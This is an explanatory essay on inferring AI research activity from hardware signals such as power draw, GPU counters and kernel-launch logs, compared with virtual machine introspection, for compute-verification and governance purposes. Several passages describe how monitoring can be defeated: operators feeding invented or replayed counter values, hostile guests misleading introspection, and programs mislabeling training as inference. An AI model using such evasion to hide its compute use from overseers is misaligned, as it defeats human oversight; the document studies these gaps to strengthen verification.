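# The semantic gap between hardware observations and records of AI research

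## Hardware signals, research records and the levels between them

An outsider can learn about the work of an AI data center from its hardware or from the written record of the research. Hardware signals include the power that chips draw, the bytes that move through their memory and the programs that start on them. The research record includes the model that somebody changed, the data they used and the question they hoped to answer. The *semantic gap* is the difference between what a low-level observer can read and the higher-level facts the observer wants to state. The term comes from virtual machine introspection, in which a monitor outside an operating system must infer what the system is doing from raw memory.

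In an invented but ordinary case, a company owns a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. Six run a chat service. A researcher uses the other two to fine-tune a small language model, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. The model has 3 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The data are 200,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, about 100 million tokens (word fragments). The researcher trains the model twice from the same starting point, first on solutions written by people and then on solutions of the same length written by a larger model. Each run takes about forty minutes. After each run, the researcher tests the new model on 1,000 problems that were not in the training data and counts the correct answers.

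A power meter on the server's supply cable would record times and power readings in watts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives an eight-GPU H100 server's rating as 10.2 kW and its measured peak during training as 8.48 kW, and estimates about 1 kW per GPU in practice. The fine-tuning would therefore raise the reading by less than 2 kW, on top of a chat load that varies with the number of users. An electricity company's smart meter, which records every fifteen minutes or every hour, would show each run as two or three slightly higher readings, or as just one.

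The chips also keep counters that track their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second from each GPU, or 72 numbers a second for this server. These counters would show two GPUs close to full utilization for forty minutes, then a shorter period of different activity, then nearly the same pattern again. None of the nine records the content of the work.

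A kernel-launch log lists every program that started on a GPU, with its name, its time and the size of the job. If the researcher trains on 64 problems at a time, a run has about 3,100 steps, and if each step starts a thousand programs, the log has about three million lines per GPU. A specialist could recognize matrix multiplications of certain shapes in a repeating order. The logs of the two runs would match almost line for line, because both runs performed the same operations on different numbers.

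The researcher might write half a page in a notebook, naming the model, the two sets of solutions and the settings, giving the two scores (say 61 and 63 percent), and noting that the difference is too small to act on without a repeat. Of the four records, only the notebook shows who wrote the solutions, which is the one thing that distinguishes the two runs.

### What runs on a GPU

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. It was first built to draw images, but it suits neural networks because they mostly multiply matrices, which splits easily into many small calculations of the same kind. A *GPU kernel* is a program that runs on such a chip, usually to do a single job such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Software on the server's main processor starts a GPU kernel in an event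 called a *kernel launch*. The software passes a grid size, which sets how many parallel pieces the job splits into, and a list of arguments, most of them memory addresses for the inputs and output. An address gives only a location, so a log of addresses does not by itself identify the numbers stored there.

*Memory traffic* is the movement of those numbers: between the arithmetic units and the GPU's own memory, across the PCIe bus that connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and over direct links between GPUs. Moving data costs energy, as arithmetic does, and this is why a power reading carries any information about the work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

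P(t) = r(t) · F(t) + P₀(t)

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy that one operation costs, and P₀ the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The trouble lies in r. It changes with the number format, with the values that the chip multiplies and with where the inputs sit; for one older generation of chips the paper cites a range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. A meter registers only P. A little expensive work and a lot of cheap work can therefore produce the same trace. (The two runs in the example, which push different numbers through the same operations, may for this reason draw very slightly different power, though it is hard to see how anyone could read the authorship of the solutions off the difference.)

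Training repeats one step thousands of times. In the *forward pass*, the model processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. In the *backward pass*, the software uses the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change to make. The *optimizer update* then changes the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A common rule of thumb counts two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass, which makes six for the two passes together. In the example, with 3 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, training takes 6 × 3 billion × 100 million, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the usual format. Two H100s running at 40 percent of that speed need 38 minutes.

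The optimizer update involves little arithmetic, but in full fine-tuning it reads and rewrites every parameter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory bandwidth to limit it, and they find it electrically quieter than the two passes before it. When many GPUs train one model together, they also have to pool their gradients at each step, and they compute less while they do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe the effect on a whole building's power, which rises and falls about once a second, in time with the steps. The rhythm varies somewhat because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, and a hot chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours.

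*Inference*, the use of a finished model, has no backward pass or optimizer update. It begins with *prefill*, a brief, arithmetic-heavy phase in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the next phase, *decode*, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so decode depends more on memory traffic than on arithmetic. A chat service handles many users in one batch and lets requests join and leave at every step, so the paper on datacentre power treats decode as having no characteristic frequency. The researcher's test on 1,000 problems also consists of prefill and decode, so its phases alone would group it with the chat service, even though its purpose ties it to the training run before it.

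### The signals and who controls them

How far an observer can trust a reading depends on who controls the equipment and software it passes through. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) distinguishes between an operator and a verifier. The *operator* runs the hardware, controls its software and issues a *declaration* of what the hardware is running. The *verifier* does not take the operator's word, and compares instrument readings with the declaration and with *reference recordings*, which are earlier measurements of known, permitted work. Kimpson's declared work consists of decode, prefill and idle time. If the company in the example had declared only a chat service, its fine-tuning would be the kind of undeclared work such a verifier is looking for.

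*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the technical options by location into features inside the chip, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The table below covers these and the software log.

| Signal | Typical sampling rate | What it measures | Who controls the reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
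| Facility meter | About 10 readings a second on the input cable of a rack or building; one per 15 minutes or hour for a smart meter | Power that everything behind the meter draws | The verifier or the electricity company, if the operator cannot reach the meter | Kimpson and colleagues; Parshall |
| Current probe on one GPU | 200,000 to 10 million readings a second | Changes in the current in the GPU's supply cable, by way of their magnetic field | The verifier, who owns the probe and needs physical access to fit it | Kimpson; Gargiulo and Kulp |
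| Built-in counters | Once a second; the chip refreshes them tens of times a second | Power, temperature, two clock speeds, utilization of processor and memory, memory in use, PCIe traffic in each direction | The operator, whose software reads them | Rahman and Tajdari; Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Kernel-launch log | One entry per launch | Software events: name, time, grid size, arguments | Whoever runs the server's system software, normally the operator | |
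| Bus and memory traffic | Once a second as a counter; every transfer with a tap | Bytes moved; with a tap, the data themselves | The operator for a counter; the verifier for a tap that both sides have vetted | Rahman and Tajdari; Baker and colleagues |

The fastest rate in the table, 10 million readings a second, is 36 billion times the slowest, one an hour, but a faster instrument is not better in every way. The probe in both H200 studies is a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply cable that responds to changes in the current. Its range begins at 34 cycles a second, and it does not register a steady current. It therefore records fluctuations in fine detail but, unlike an ordinary meter, does not directly measure the energy used. The highest sampling rate also adds little, because Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the frequency content of AI work below about 20,000 cycles a second, and Kimpson's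 sampling rate, one-fiftieth of theirs, still covers that range. The slower rate makes long recordings practical. Kimpson kept 23.4 hours of current readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp worked with separate five-second recordings.

The built-in counters have a different weakness, which is that an operator who controls the software can report invented values or replay old readings from permitted work while running something else. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs guarantees that such an operator cannot alter the counters or switch off their reading, and cannot feed invented values into the monitor. Both guarantees would have to come from the hardware, but according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* the tamper-resistant paths and trustworthy monitoring firmware do not exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that without trusted readings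 from the hardware, an owner can repurpose powerful GPUs for malicious use without anyone noticing.

If the party under suspicion only rents the machine, the cloud company can trust its own counters, because the customer controls the programs that run on the GPU but not the host's operating system or the hardware. A regulator who receives those counters from the cloud company still has to trust the cloud company.

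Of the five, the kernel-launch log gives the most detail about computation but is the least physical, since software produces it and can falsify it. Detailed tracing can also slow the work it records. A tap on the links between chips would give a verifier comparable detail without relying on the operator's software, but Baker and colleagues list designing such taps and analyzing the data they collect among the unsolved problems. They add that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

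### Six levels of statement

Several kinds of statement lie between a row of power readings and a page of a notebook, and an observer may be able to support some but not others. It helps to separate six *levels*, listed here in rising order, each with a sentence about the opening case.

1. **Operation:** "At 14:02:07 GPU 7 multiplied two matrices of a certain size."
2. **Kind of work:** "GPUs 7 and 8 were training a model while the other six served one."
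3. **Amount of computation:** "The training between 14:00 and 14:38 took about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations."
4. **Model:** "The training changed the weights of the company's 3-billion-parameter model, version 2."
5. **Experiment:** "Two training runs, alike except for who wrote the solutions, and two evaluations on the same 1,000 problems tested whether the authorship matters."
6. **Research goal:** "The company wants to know whether it can stop paying people to write training solutions."

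A *run* is one execution of a job, whether training, fine-tuning, evaluation or serving. An *experiment* is one or more runs that somebody makes to answer a question, together with the comparison that answers it. The four runs in the example form one experiment because the researcher intends to compare them. They would still be one experiment if they had taken place on different machines or a week apart, with unrelated work in between.

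The levels are ordered by distance from the hardware, but an observer need not work through them in sequence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much computation ran without considering what kind it was. Someone might also recognize a model from the shape of its matrices without knowing why it is running. But the upper levels depend on facts that are not in the chips. Two companies could run the same experiment for different reasons, one to save money on data and the other to find out whether a model's mistakes pass into the models that learn from it, and their hardware would behave the same way.

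In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found a similar boundary in what cloud companies can tell about their customers' work. The companies already hold billing data, such as the number and type of chips and the hours of use, and technical data about whole clusters, such as power consumption and network traffic. Some also collect data on single machines, such as how busy the chips' arithmetic units are. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably use this information to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the amount of computation. But cloud companies deliberately keep themselves from inspecting customers' code, training data and settings, and without these a provider could not confirm which data went into a model or whether a particular evaluation took place. Of the six levels, the second and third looked feasible to determine for large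 jobs, but a provider could not determine most of what a researcher would call the content of the work.

### What a research record contains

A *research record* is a statement of what an experiment was. In practice, its parts are often scattered across configuration files, the code's version history, experiment-tracking software and messages between colleagues. A full record for the opening case would have these fields.

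| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Question | Do solutions from a larger model teach as well as solutions from people? |
| Starting model | The 3-billion-parameter model, version 2, with a checksum of its weights file |
| Data | 200,000 problems; solution set A (people) and set B (larger model) |
| Code and settings | Version of the training program, learning rate, 64 problems per step, one pass through the data, random seed |
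| Runs | Two trainings and two evaluations, with the GPUs used and the start and end times |
| Comparison | Share of the same 1,000 problems that each new model answers correctly |
| Result | 61 percent with set A, 63 percent with set B |
| Interpretation | Difference within the range of chance; repeat with new random seeds |
| Responsibility | Who proposed the experiment, who or what carried it out, who approved it |

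The field for the runs is closest to the instruments, since a meter or counter has a clock and belongs to a known machine. Some settings leave an indirect mark. For example, each step takes roughly twice as long when it has twice as many problems. The question, the interpretation and the responsibility leave no identifiable mark in a trace. Recording who carried out the work is less of a formality than it was, because it may now have been a piece of software.

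### Why outside evidence matters

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, now do part of the research at the leading companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by early September reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers now run more experiments, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a 29 November interview in which Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

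Both accounts come from the companies themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice or whether human oversight can keep up with it. The paper proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. Hardware readings may not reveal the automation either. If an agent had run the fine-tuning experiment in place of the researcher, its own work would have consisted of prefill and decode on some GPU, the same phases as the chat service next to it.

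International agreements would raise the same problem under harder conditions, because a state that restrains its own AI development will want to know that its rivals do the same. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large-scale computation comply with the rules and establishing that no undeclared uses exist. The first task requires the operator's records, which can contain every field in the table above but come from the party under inspection, who may have reason to leave something out. The second requires readings that the operator cannot easily forge. A sealed meter on a supply cable can provide them, but they reveal very little about what the power was used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-center computation are not verifiable today but could become so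 after about five years of serious effort.

Most proposals target very large training runs, but much research is small-scale. Heim and colleagues recommend filtering first by scale, which would exclude the vast majority of jobs. A United States executive order, in force until January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than fifty million times the size of each run in the example. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Parshall uses for his thresholds, is far stricter. It would still not require registration of clusters below the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, and the server with the chat service and the mathematics experiment has eight.

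## How virtual machine introspection recovers meaning from raw memory

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. Software called the *hypervisor* divides up the hardware, and the operating system inside each virtual machine is called a *guest*. The hypervisor can read all of a guest's memory and processor registers, but it has no built-in representation of files, users or programs, because the guest's software creates those.

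*Architectural Introspection and Applications* (Litty, 2010) traces the semantic gap to a 2001 position paper by Chen and Noble, who proposed adding security services in the layer beneath the operating system. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its logs but has no access to the hypervisor's logs. However, the hypervisor registers keystrokes, disk transfers and memory accesses, while security rules concern questions such as whether the web server may open the password file. Chen and Noble called this difference the semantic gap.

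The lower layer is also easier to trust, mostly because it is small. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014) counted half a million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. Between 2006 and early 2014, the public register of security flaws gained 24 entries for Xen and 903 for Linux.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, named virtual machine introspection and built a working monitor, Livewire. Intrusion detectors at the time ran either on the machine they protected, where they could examine it closely but an intruder could disable them, or on the network, where they were safer but could examine only packets. Livewire ran outside the guest and read its memory. To interpret that memory, Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted *crash*, a tool for examining a Linux system's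 memory after a failure, because they realized that reading a live guest from outside is nearly the same as reading a crash dump.

They tested six security checks on one Debian Linux guest with 256 MB of memory, using publicly available attack programs. One check searched the whole memory for text typical of those programs. The string "adore" was specific enough to identify one of them in files on disk, but it caused false alarms in a search of all memory. Another check, the "lie detector", asked the guest for its list of running programs and compared the answer with a list rebuilt from memory. It worked especially well against rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's presence, because every rootkit in the test hid something from the guest's own list.

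### From raw bytes to a list of processes

A *process* is a running program. Linux describes each process in a block of memory called a *task_struct*, and each block holds the address of the next, forming a ring. To list the processes, an observer has to find one block, follow the ring and read a few fields in each block.

The first obstacle is that these addresses are *virtual addresses*, which the processor converts to physical ones using *page tables*. *From RAM to revelation* (2026) describes this arrangement for Windows, and Linux uses the same hardware. Physical memory consists of 4 KB frames, virtual memory consists of pages of the same size, and the tables record which page lies in which frame. Neighboring pages may be far apart in physical memory. A processor register called CR3 holds the physical address of the top table.

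The observer also needs a starting point. Kernel programmers give names, or *symbols*, to fixed locations, and the symbol for the first process block in Linux is *init_task*. In a 64-bit Linux guest shown in the documentation of Heimdall, an introspection tool, *init_task* has the virtual address 0xffffffff8340fcc0. According to sec.today's *Windows Memory Introspection with IceBox*, in the most common 64-bit address-translation scheme, the top 16 bits of an address are ignored, the next 36 give four table positions of 9 bits each, and the last 12 give a position within the page.

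1. Split the address. It gives the table positions 511, 510, 26 and 15, and a position of 3,264 bytes within the page.
2. Read CR3 and go to the top table. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so entry 511 begins 4,088 bytes into the table. It contains the physical address of the next table.
3. Take entry 510 in that table, entry 26 in the one after it and entry 15 in the last. The last entry gives the frame. (Where the kernel uses larger pages, the search ends a table or two sooner.)
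4. Go 3,264 bytes into the frame, where the first process block begins. In Heimdall's guest a block is 13,696 bytes long, so this one extends over five pages, and the observer may have to translate an address for each.
5. Find the field called *tasks*, which holds the address of the next block's *tasks* field. Subtract the field's offset, its distance from the start of the block, to find where the next block begins.
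6. Read the process number and the name at their own offsets, then repeat from step 5 until the ring returns to the first block.

The offsets depend most on prior knowledge. The configuration instructions for LibVMI, an open-source introspection library, give a sample for the Linux kernel 2.6.18 in which *tasks* is 268 bytes into the block and the process number is 312 bytes in. The previous block points to *tasks*, so the number is 44 bytes after that address. *Dynamic configuration of LibVMI using Rekall* (2017) lists the equivalent offsets for Windows XP as 136 and 132 bytes, which puts the number 4 bytes before the address. An observer who used the Linux offsets on a Windows guest would still read some number, and it might look reasonable.

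Working tools follow the same route with a few precautions. Volatility Foundation's *Source code for volatility3.plugins.linux.pslist* (2021) goes around the ring forward and then backward and skips any block that fails a validity check, so one broken link need not stop it from reading the rest of the list. Volatility Foundation's *Linux Command Reference* shows sample output from an older version. In the first line, a few fields from a few kilobytes of memory become a record that an administrator can use: a process called "init", number 1, belonged to user 0 and started on 17 August 2012 at 19:55:38.

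If the company with the mathematics experiment had fine-tuned its model inside a virtual machine, the list would probably contain a process called "python", with a number and a start time. The second run would appear under the same name about forty minutes later.

### Where the key comes from

Address translation follows the processor's manual and works for any guest on that type of processor, but the symbol's address and the offsets are valid only for one build of one kernel. An introspection tool needs that address and those offsets to interpret the guest's memory, and most research on introspection has been about obtaining them with less work.

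Experts wrote the earliest keys by hand. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 data structures of 231 types in the core of one running Linux kernel, and a process block alone had more than fifty fields. A new kernel version came out every two or three months, with corrections to older versions every few weeks. Any of these releases, or a different compiler, could move a field. Experts working on Windows also have no source code to consult. Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues (2011), in *Virtuoso*, mention a security company that needed 60 hours to work out the new networking code in Windows Vista.

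Source code and debugging data remove much of this work. A compiler determines where each field of a data structure is stored, and it can record those locations in a file for debugging. Livewire used such a file to interpret the guest's memory. The file must match the guest's exact kernel, and according to LibVMI's documentation, users must create new symbol files for each kernel version.

A tool that knows the layout of every type must still work out which bytes hold which type, because the kernel constantly creates and discards structures. Some tools therefore analyze the source code to find what each pointer can point to, then follow the pointers through memory. This can fail even when the guest is behaving normally. In Linux, a directory entry awaiting deletion may still point to memory that the kernel has since reused. The kernel never follows that pointer, but a tool that does will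 misread what is there now. *Semantic view re-creation for the secure monitoring of virtual machines* (Carbone, 2012) combines analysis of the code with analysis of memory to map the kernel's structures more accurately and completely.

Researchers can also learn how to interpret memory partly by observing a running system. In one technique that Jain and colleagues describe, researchers change data structure fields in a clean guest one at a time and note which changes crash it. A value that always causes a crash cannot occur in a working structure of that type, which gives researchers a rule for recognizing real structures. This rule is based on what the kernel needs to run, so it is harder to evade than one based on typical values.

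#### Borrowing the guest's own programs

Every guest contains programs that list its processes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built Virtuoso to reproduce the logic of these programs outside the guest. A programmer writes a few lines that call the operating system's public function for listing processes and marks where the answer will appear. This program runs in a clean copy of the guest on an emulator, which records every instruction, including those inside the kernel. Virtuoso then works backward from the answer, keeps the instructions that contributed to it and translates them into a Python program. The Python program runs outside the guest and reads the guest's memory, but writes only to a private copy.

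The team generated six tools for each of three operating systems: Windows, Linux and Haiku. They chose Haiku, a little-used system, because they did not know its internals and so could not rely on that knowledge when generating the tools. The programmer needs to know only the public functions, but Virtuoso must also recognize the routines that reserve memory.

The method's main weakness is that a recording covers only the path the program took during that run. To measure the effect, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made 24 recordings of the Windows process lister and built tools from random selections of them. A tool built from one recording was unreliable, while one built from twelve was fairly reliable. They also point out that the complete set of paths is hard to determine, which makes it hard to guarantee a tool's reliability. The method could not produce tools that depend on several processes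 at once or on code that moves between runs.

*Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) introduced VMST, which avoids the problem of missing paths by using the complete inspection program. A program such as *ps*, the standard Linux command for listing processes, runs on a trusted copy of the guest's operating system in a separate virtual machine. When the copy's kernel reads data relevant to the inspection, VMST fetches them from the observed guest instead. The code is the same on both machines and only the data differ, so *ps* lists the observed guest's processes.

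The hard part is choosing which reads to redirect. In Fu and Lin's example, a tiny program that prints its own process number makes 27 requests to the kernel. Most of them load libraries and reserve memory, and only one is for the number. If VMST also redirected the data the kernel uses to keep track of what to do next, the trusted machine would crash. VMST therefore has to recognize when the kernel is serving the relevant request and when it has been interrupted to handle a keystroke or a timer.

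Fu and Lin tested 15 unmodified common utilities on 20 versions of the Linux kernel. The utilities ran with an average overhead of 9.3 times compared with normal use. VMST needs no list of offsets, but it needs a trusted copy of the right operating system version, so somebody has to know which version to install. It also needs the conventions by which programs make requests to the kernel.

#### Working from processor events

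Litty's approach tells processes apart without using any of the kernel's data structures. On the processors in question, each process has its own set of page tables, and the operating system must load their address into the CR3 register before the process can run. A hypervisor can therefore distinguish processes by monitoring CR3. An earlier system, Antfarm, tracked processes on the same principle. By itself, the register shows only that a process exists and when it runs, not its name.

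Litty built Patagonix to name the programs running in a guest. It first marks all of the guest's pages as non-executable, so that the processor stops and alerts the hypervisor whenever code on a new page is about to run. Patagonix then compares the page with a database of digital fingerprints from known programs. If it finds a match, it lets the code run but write-protects the page, so that any later attempt to change it leads to a new check. Operating systems adjust some addresses in a program when they load it, and Patagonix has to undo those adjustments before the fingerprints can match. It needs the rules of the program's file format to do this.

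Such formats rarely change, because compilers and operating systems from many suppliers depend on them. The same Patagonix prototype worked on Windows XP and two generations of Linux, with a separate identifier for each format. In one demonstration, a rootkit hid the card game *freecell.exe* from the Windows Task Manager, but Patagonix still listed it.

Litty acknowledges that the method is less flexible than reading the kernel's structures. Patagonix can identify an *interpreter*, a program that carries out instructions from a text file, but it cannot identify the text file. This limit matters a good deal for AI research because researchers write most training programs in Python, which runs through an interpreter. Patagonix could establish that Python was running and probably recognize the numerical libraries it had loaded, if they were in the database, but the two fine-tuning runs would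 look alike, as they did in the kernel-launch logs.

### Benign and hostile guests

By 2014 the term "semantic gap" covered two problems of very different difficulty, which Jain and colleagues proposed naming separately. The *weak semantic gap* is the engineering problem of building introspection tools for a guest whose kernel behaves as expected. They considered it largely solved, on evidence that included Virtuoso and VMST. The *strong semantic gap*, which they considered unsolved, is the problem of learning the truth about a guest that may actively mislead the observer about its data structures.

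Published attacks show that software in control of a guest can cause a monitor to reach a false conclusion about what is running, even when the monitor reads the guest's memory correctly. Isolating the monitor protects its code from tampering but doesn't prevent these attacks, because the data still come from the guest.

Each way of getting a key relies on the guest in some respect. Hand-written rules and debugging data work only if the kernel in memory uses the layout its developers gave it. Virtuoso and VMST both depend on the clean copy and the observed guest behaving alike. The name in a process block is just text that the guest stored there, and *Introspections on the Semantic Gap* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2015) notes that it is hard to verify that this name describes what the process is really doing.

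Garfinkel and Rosenblum knew of the difficulty from the start. They assumed that code inside the guest might be wholly malicious and treated everything they read from it as suspect, but most of their checks had to rely on assumptions about the kernel's structure. They accepted that an intruder who altered that structure might evade those checks, and they added protection for some of the most sensitive parts of the kernel.

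Patagonix comes closer to a solution, because a guest cannot run a process without using the processor's mechanisms. Litty calls it *tamper-evident*, meaning that it either identifies code correctly or reports that it cannot. Jain and colleagues nevertheless group it with methods that rely on an administrator to know which code is safe. Both descriptions seem fair. Patagonix gives strong evidence of which known program is running, but the fingerprint does not show whether that program is harmless or what someone is using it for.

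The importance of the strong gap depends on who controls the guest. Jain and colleagues defend tools that cover only the weak gap by arguing that operating systems are usually benign. That assumption is reasonable for a company that monitors its own servers for intruders, since it installed the kernel and has the matching debugging file. It is much less reasonable for a cloud company whose customer chooses the kernel, or for a verifier inspecting an AI data center whose operator may have had months to prepare.

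Two of the remedies that Jain and colleagues suggest are relevant to such a verifier. One is to compare sources that should agree, such as the page-table address in CR3 and the address in the block of the process that is supposedly running. A mismatch is evidence of deception even if the observer cannot tell what the truth is. The other comes from a system called InkTag, in which the guest must supply evidence, in a form the hypervisor can check, that it carried out a request properly. The observer then doesn't have to work everything out from raw memory, but the guest has to be modified to cooperate, which an operator might refuse.

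### Three questions for a low-level observer

The history of introspection suggests three questions to ask about any attempt to infer a higher-level fact from a low-level reading, whether the reading comes from memory, a counter or a power meter.

- Does the fact leave any trace in what the observer can read?
- Does the observer hold a key that connects the trace with its meaning?
- Can the observed party change what the trace means?

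Introspection can recover the list of processes in a benign guest because the list is in memory, a debugging file describes its layout, and the kernel uses that layout. A hostile guest may leave the data and the file unchanged and still change what the data means. A test with cooperative software therefore shows only that the data is in memory and that a description of its layout is available, and whether a hostile guest's kernel still uses that layout needs a separate check.

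A missing trace is the hardest failure to repair. Nobody can tell who wrote the mathematics solutions from a kernel-launch log that is identical for both runs, however good the key is. A trace can also disappear before a monitor looks for it. Searching a guest's memory can take from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, according to Jain and colleagues, so a monitor that searches periodically may miss a process that starts and finishes between two searches. A utility meter that takes one reading an hour has this weakness to a much greater degree.

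Where a trace exists, the source of the information needed to interpret it depends on the instrument. For a kernel-launch log, work on decompiling neural-network programs offers a way to reconstruct a model's layers from the logged operations. Power readings have no equivalent of the compiler's file, so interpreting them requires reference recordings. An operator who can corrupt those recordings can change what every later reading appears to mean.

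### Facts that the machine does not store

The comparison with introspection has an important limit. The guest's memory contains a process list because the kernel needs it to manage the processes. Programmers designed the data structures, named the fields and wrote code that depends on them. The observer has to find this existing description and read it as the guest's own software does.

All the methods that produce a readable list use such existing descriptions. A debugging file gives the layout of the kernel's records, Virtuoso and VMST reuse programs that already print the answer, and Patagonix compares code with a catalog of programs that people have named. No standard command on a GPU server prints the purpose of an experiment, so Virtuoso would have nothing to record and VMST would have nothing to redirect.

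A developer can test an introspection tool by running *ps* inside a clean guest and comparing the output with the process list the tool reconstructed from memory. An inferred research goal is harder to check, because the verifier would have to ask the researchers, and the verifier is trying not to rely on their word.

The memory of the server's main processor lies between these cases. During the fine-tuning, it would probably contain the training script, the settings and the names of the data files. A monitor with a suitable key might find that one run used a file called "human_solutions" and the other a file called "model_solutions", which is the detail missing from the GPU logs. This would be a large part of the research record. But processor makers have worked on ways to prevent such inspection. Jain and colleagues describe an Intel feature that lets a hypervisor manage a program's memory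 without reading the contents.

Even with full access, a monitor can't rely on a file's name, because somebody typed it and it may not match the contents. The research goal may not be on the server at all. In the opening case, a manager might have mentioned wanting to stop paying people for solutions only in a meeting, or in a message on another computer. A monitor could then recover the script, both data sets and the two scores from the server's memory without finding any mention of the payments.

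## From GPU kernel launches to mathematical operations and layers

A kernel-launch log comes close to listing individual operations, the lowest of the six levels, because most GPU kernels carry out one operation or part of one. The next unit up is a *layer*, a fixed group of operations that a language model repeats a few dozen times between input and output, each time with different weights.

### One line of PyTorch on its way to the chip

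Most researchers write training programs in PyTorch, a Python library whose commands resemble mathematical notation. MLC's tutorial *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* traces two such commands on an NVIDIA B200, a newer chip than the H100. The first, `torch.mm(a, b, out=c)`, multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The second applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number in the result with zero. The multiplication reaches the chip in five steps.

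1. **Framework operation.** PyTorch checks where the matrices are and which number format they use, then passes the job to NVIDIA's matrix library.
2. **Library choice.** The library holds many ready-made GPU kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one to suit the sizes, the format and the chip. In the tutorial its name contained "nvjet_sm100", where "sm100" is NVIDIA's code for the chip generation.
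3. **Launch.** Software on the main processor starts the GPU kernel with a grid of 512 blocks. A block is a group of parallel threads, here 256, that runs on one of the chip's 148 processing units. The launch call took 51 microseconds.
4. **Execution.** The chip finished the multiplication in 93 microseconds. ReLU started 0.2 microseconds later and took 11.
5. **Counters.** In a separate session, a profiler found the chip's arithmetic side at 78 percent of its peak and the connection to external memory at 13 percent.

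Information is lost along the way. The variable names stay in Python, and the name "mm" stays in PyTorch. The library receives sizes and addresses, and the chip receives instructions. If `a` held a batch of mathematics problems and `b` held a layer's weights, nothing from step 3 onward would record that.

### What a launch log holds

Besides the GPU kernel's name, start time and grid size, a typical log line contains its duration and a *correlation number*. Tools need this number because the main processor doesn't wait for the GPU, so the launch call and the execution are separate events with their own times. In MLC's trace, the launch call for ReLU returned 5 microseconds before ReLU began, because the multiplication was still running. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Activity API*, the manual for the interface that most tracing tools use, specifies that both records contain the same correlation number,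 so a tool can pair them without guessing from their times.

A GPU kernel's name is the easiest part to read. A specialist would recognize "nvjet" as matrix multiplication, and many library names also include the size of the tiles the kernel divides its result into and whether it reads an input transposed. But the names change with the library version and the chip, so an observer needs an up-to-date catalog, much as an introspection tool needs a new symbol file for each operating-system build. Engineers who write their own kernels can also give them any name.

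A logger that intercepts the launch call can also save its arguments. For a matrix multiplication, these must include the three matrix dimensions in some form, but NVIDIA does not publish how its library packs them. An observer with these arguments is in much the same position as someone with a process block from a guest's memory but no list of offsets.

Logs can also be incomplete. Tracing tools collect records in buffers, and according to NVIDIA's manual, a small buffer may lose timestamps if too many launches arrive at once. The default buffer holds about 100,000 records. The interface counts the records it drops, so a tool can at least report how many are missing.

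### Matching launches with framework operations

To connect a log line with a PyTorch command, a profiler needs a second link, from the launch call to the software that made it. Usually, the software passes an identification number to the tracing interface before it starts an operation. The interface stores that number next to the correlation number of every launch that follows, until the software removes it. The profiler can then use the correlation number to trace a GPU kernel to its launch call, and the identification number to trace that call to the operation.

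NVIDIA's tracing software assigns the correlation number, but the program being observed supplies the upper number. In the example code of eunomia-dev's *CUPTI External Correlation Tutorial*, the program marks the start of an "initialization" phase, then reserves memory and copies data. The tool groups these actions under initialization because the programmer assigned them that number. Text labels work the same way. The timeline in MLC's tutorial has bars marked "BF16 GEMM" (a 16-bit matrix multiplication) and "ReLU" because the script contains those words. If a program labeled a training step "inference", the timeline would show it as inference.

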